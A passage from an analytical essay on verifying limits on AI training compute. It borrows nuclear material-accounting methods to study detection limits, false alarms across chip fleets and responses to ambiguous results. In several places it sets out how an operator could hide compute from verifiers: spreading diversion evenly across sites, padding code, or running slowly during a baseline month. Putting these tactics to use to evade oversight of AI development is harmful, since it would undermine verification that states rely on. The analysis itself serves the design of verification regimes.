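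The best-known official answer came from LASCAR, a forum on large reprocessing plants that brought together France, Germany, Japan, the UK, the US, the European safeguards agency Euratom and the IAEA. Its main finding, in 1992, was that a wide range of techniques was available to safeguard such plants effectively, as Kurihara reports in *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum*. This did not refute Miller's arithmetic, and *Enhancing the Traditional IAEA Safeguards Regime*, part of a 1995 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, accepted that conventional accountancy alone seemed unable to verify a large plant to within 8 kg a year. It said inspectors were adding instruments that follow solutions from tank to tank, more frequent inventories, and checks of the plant's design for unmonitored routes by which material could leave. The disagreement was mainly about whether these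 additions could make up for the weakness of the accounts.

Lyman, who revisited Miller's argument in 2005, was not convinced that they could. Staff at the British reprocessing plant Thorp had described their near-real-time accounting as fully operational in 2001. A few years later, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed the growing loss for eight months. The first warning did come from the accounts, which showed an unusual shipper/receiver difference, but by then more than 20 significant quantities had leaked.

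Compute has its own version of the large-plant problem, because the error grows with the number of chips while the significant quantity does not. An uncertainty of 5.9% of capacity over 90 days reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 22,000 chips and 10^26 FLOP at about 218,000.

The Office of Technology Assessment also reported that inspectors often lacked good data on the size of operators' measurement errors and rarely had firm grounds to challenge an operator. Without data on these errors, a detection probability means nothing. The IAEA later estimated them by comparing its own measurements with the operators' measurements of identical samples over time. A compute verifier could build a similar record by comparing the declared time and energy of each job it re-executes with its own results, though it would currently start with almost no data.

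### Splitting the balance over time

Rudolf Avenhaus and J. Jaech showed in 1981 that balancing a plant's material accounts every month instead of every year, or dividing the plant into smaller areas, doesn't help inspectors detect a small, slow loss.

Suppose a thief takes 8 kg over a year in equal monthly amounts, and each month's MUF has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The errors partly cancel over the year, so the standard deviation of the total is about 3.5 kg. A single test of the total, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, detects the theft 75% of the time. If the inspectors test each month separately, they have to raise the threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm across the twelve tests at 5%. Each month's loss of 0.67 kg is far below that threshold, and the chance that at least one test detects the theft is only 26%.

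*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) outlines the general proof. For any known pattern of losses, the best test weights the monthly MUFs to suit that pattern. But inspectors don't know the pattern, and the thief can choose the one that is hardest to detect. Against such a thief, the test with the highest guaranteed chance of detecting the loss adds up all the MUFs and ignores the inventories in between.

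Monthly tests, however, are much better at detecting a sudden loss, such as 8 kg in a single month. Sandia National Laboratories says that smaller balances help inspectors work out where or when material disappeared, and that a better test exists if they know the pattern of loss. Avenhaus and colleagues stress that a test of the yearly total gives no answer until the year is over. Tests that run continuously can give an earlier warning, but none of those they compared was best in all circumstances.

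The proof does not rely on conservation of mass, so it could in principle apply to compute. But it requires a fixed false-alarm probability, unfalsified records, and normally distributed errors with zero mean and a known spread. Unaccounted compute only partly meets these conditions.

The main difference is the shared error. Suppose an operator hides 5.9% of a site's capacity every month, and the verifier has already subtracted its best estimate of the honest gap. Each month's figure has an independent error of 1% of capacity and a shared error of 5% that is the same every month. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test of one month detects the hidden work 31% of the time, and a test of the whole year detects it 32% of the time. Waiting for a full year of data brings almost no benefit because the hidden work and the shared error grow at the same rate. The verifier might as well test every month,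 since the twelve results would nearly always agree and the extra tests would add few false alarms.

*Evaluation of Test- and Estimation Procedures for the Detection of Material Losses*, a German nuclear study, describes one remedy. If extra surveillance can ensure that nothing goes missing during an earlier period, inspectors can use that period to correct for any constant error. A compute verifier could likewise watch a site very closely for a month, record the discrepancy that occurs without cheating, and subtract it from the discrepancies in later months. This would work only if the operator kept running similar jobs and had not deliberately run slowly during the first month.

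Avenhaus and Jaech's result changes again if the verifier tests against a worst-case range instead of a bell curve. The verifier sets the power limit high enough that no honest operator should exceed it if the inputs are right. Extra tests then don't add false alarms, so the verifier doesn't need to raise the threshold. Closing the balance daily also stops an operator from using the leftover margin from quiet weeks to hide one burst of work. It does not help against an operator who hides 5.9% every day, so the original conclusion still holds for slow diversion.

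Splitting the balance by site could expose careless cheating. If ten similar sites share an error, and nine have a gap of 13% while the tenth has a gap of 20%, the tenth needs an explanation. The proof also shows that the hardest diversion to detect follows the same pattern as the errors, so an operator would respond by taking an equal share from each of the ten sites. That is easy with plutonium, but a training run spread over ten sites needs fast connections between them, and more people have to know about it. A large run also has to continue for weeks on many chips at once. The verifier therefore knows more about the likely pattern than a nuclear inspector does, and a specialised test that uses this knowledge can outperform a test of the total.

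### False alarms across a fleet

Another problem with testing individual chips frequently is the number of false alarms. Kimpson's supply-current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Because this estimate is based on a single event, the true rate for the fleet could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 63,000 an hour.

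No inspectorate could investigate each of these alarms. For the whole fleet to raise only one false alarm a day, each chip would have to average 274 years between false alarms. To demonstrate a rate that low with 95% confidence, the verifier would need about 7.2 million chip-hours without a false alarm, which the whole fleet would take three days to run. The verifier would also need to know that all the work in those three days was honest.

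A stricter alarm rule might help. Kimpson's monitor still caught every episode of hidden training when the rule required five unusual windows in a row instead of three out of five. A verifier could also ignore any alarm that lasts less than, say, ten minutes, but that would have missed every episode in Kimpson's test.

Counting alarms across the fleet is probably more practical. If honest use sets off an average of 11,364 alarms an hour and the alarms are independent, the standard deviation is about 107. A secret run that started on 1,000 chips and set off an alarm on each would raise the count by more than nine standard deviations. But counting doesn't average out errors that affect the whole fleet. If the verifier had underestimated the honest rate by 10%, the ordinary total would be about 1,100 higher than expected, which would look like the same secret run. A software update that slightly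 changed every chip's current could have the same effect.

The verifier should also consider the consequences of a false alarm when setting the threshold. Lyman, arguing for more sensitive nuclear tests, points out that people accept false alarms at airport security because the alternative is worse. But a bag search takes only a few minutes. If every alarm led to an accusation against a state, even one a month might be too many. A sensitive threshold makes more sense if the usual response is to rerun one more job.

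### Combining the balances

The verifier doesn't have to rely on one balance. Suppose the 100,000-chip cluster declares jobs that come to 40% of its capacity over the 90 days, and the verifier has confirmed them. Each source of evidence then limits the hidden compute:

| Evidence | Most hidden compute (FLOP) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 7.8 × 10^26 | No unregistered chips |
| Chip count and confirmed jobs | 4.7 × 10^26 | The jobs needed the declared operations |
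| Power | 4.6 × 10^25 | All the conditions behind the 5.9% limit |
| Current signatures | 4.7 × 10^24 | The monitor misjudges only 0.6% of the time |

The power limit counts 8-bit operations and the others count operations in the declared format. The last figure assumes that the operator can hide work only within the 0.6% of windows that Kimpson's monitor wrongly flagged while a small model generated text on one chip.

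If all four limits are valid, the smallest one applies, so averaging them would be a mistake. But the smaller limits depend on more fragile assumptions. If a verifier reported only the last figure, the other side could dispute the whole finding by challenging one experiment. Reporting each limit with its assumptions is safer, because the parties can then see which limits still hold if an assumption fails.

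Combining tests helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two independent tests each miss a violation 30% of the time, both miss it 9% of the time. If the same trick defeats both, they both miss it 30% of the time. *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) examines this issue for the two main tests in nuclear material accounting. One compares the operator's data with the inspectors', and the other compares the books with the physical inventory. The two results are statistically dependent, but in a realistic case, treating them as independent loses little accuracy.

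Compute verifiers probably can't ignore code padding. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could add unnecessary instructions to its code, which would inflate the declared operations that both the chip-hour balance and the energy balance credit. Pairing either balance with a method that reads the code is therefore better than pairing the two balances with each other.

Some methods can't be combined in their strictest forms. For training, Baker and colleagues point out that two of their own options contradict each other. The chip-hour option assumes that the operator runs as efficiently as possible, which normally involves repeating some calculations, but the most cautious version of the energy option assumes that no calculations are repeated. No operator could satisfy a verifier who applied both.

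Other combinations of checks do close gaps. An operator might run a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its power signature, and use the time saved for something else. The signature check would miss this, but a careful estimate of how long the job should have taken might reveal it.

Adding tests also adds false alarms, which is why Avenhaus and colleagues warn against running every available test at once. With four independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. Requiring at least two alarms before acting cuts the chance of a false response to 1.4%. But if each test has a 60% chance of catching a real violation, the same requirement also cuts the chance of detection from 97% to 82%. A compromise would be to ask a question after one alarm and inspect after two.

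Evidence from people doesn't depend on conversion factors, so it doesn't share these errors. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and a secret run would need researchers, data-centre staff and officials to keep quiet. But a lack of reports is only weak evidence that there was no secret run, because a state could limit the secret to a small, loyal group.

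### After an ambiguous result

Many results will still be ambiguous, and nuclear inspectors have often taken a long time to resolve theirs. In 2002 Euratom found an unacceptable MUF at the Cadarache plant in France and took about two years to accept the operator's explanation. In 2003 Japan admitted a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant. A few months later it attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to scraps of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known those amounts so precisely.

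South Africa is a more encouraging case and a closer parallel. In the early 1990s the IAEA had to judge whether the country had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had produced. According to *Enhancing the Traditional IAEA Safeguards Regime*, inspectors reconstructed almost 15 years of the enrichment plant's history from its operating records. Some records of the tails were missing, and the plant had often been shut down, once for two years. After allowing for the shutdowns and confirming that the records were authentic, the IAEA concluded that the declared figures were probably correct. A compute verifier would likewise have to use capacity, downtime and logs to resolve a gap in past production. The inspectors succeeded largely because South Africa cooperated, and they could also examine the uranium.

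Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses for compute, from mild to severe:

- **Clarification.** The verifier asks the operator to explain. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle such questions routinely, as in some arms-control treaties.
- **Focused investigation.** The verifier re-executes more jobs, checks more chips or interviews more staff at the site in question.
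- **More intrusive checks.** Tests that normally reveal only a pass or a fail could give more detail, and more people could examine the operator's declarations. As a last resort, the verifier could read the code itself.
- **A pause.** The operator switches off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
- **Partial penalties.** The other parties impose a reduced penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability, without waiting for proof.

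The early steps need deadlines. In the 100,000-chip example, hidden work could reach 10^25 FLOP in 20 days, so a two-year exchange of letters would be too slow. A pause stops any violation on the declared chips at once, but at $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, switching off 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day. A two-week pause would cost $67 million, so the parties might agree in advance on who pays if the operator turns out to be innocent.

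A focused investigation can examine saved records of the period in doubt and watch the next period more closely, but it can't remeasure the original period. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely so that verifiers can analyse them again when their methods improve, which means an operator considering a violation would have to evade tests that don't exist yet.

Partial penalties address a different tactic, in which an operator commits several small, ambiguous violations that together amount to a serious one. To recognise this, the verifier has to keep a running total. If a site's unaccounted compute could be as high as 4 × 10^24 FLOP each month, no single month reaches the EU threshold, but the third month takes the possible total past it, to 1.2 × 10^25. An honest operator with the same uncertain utilisation would reach that total just as quickly, so the running total should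 trigger a closer inspection before a penalty.
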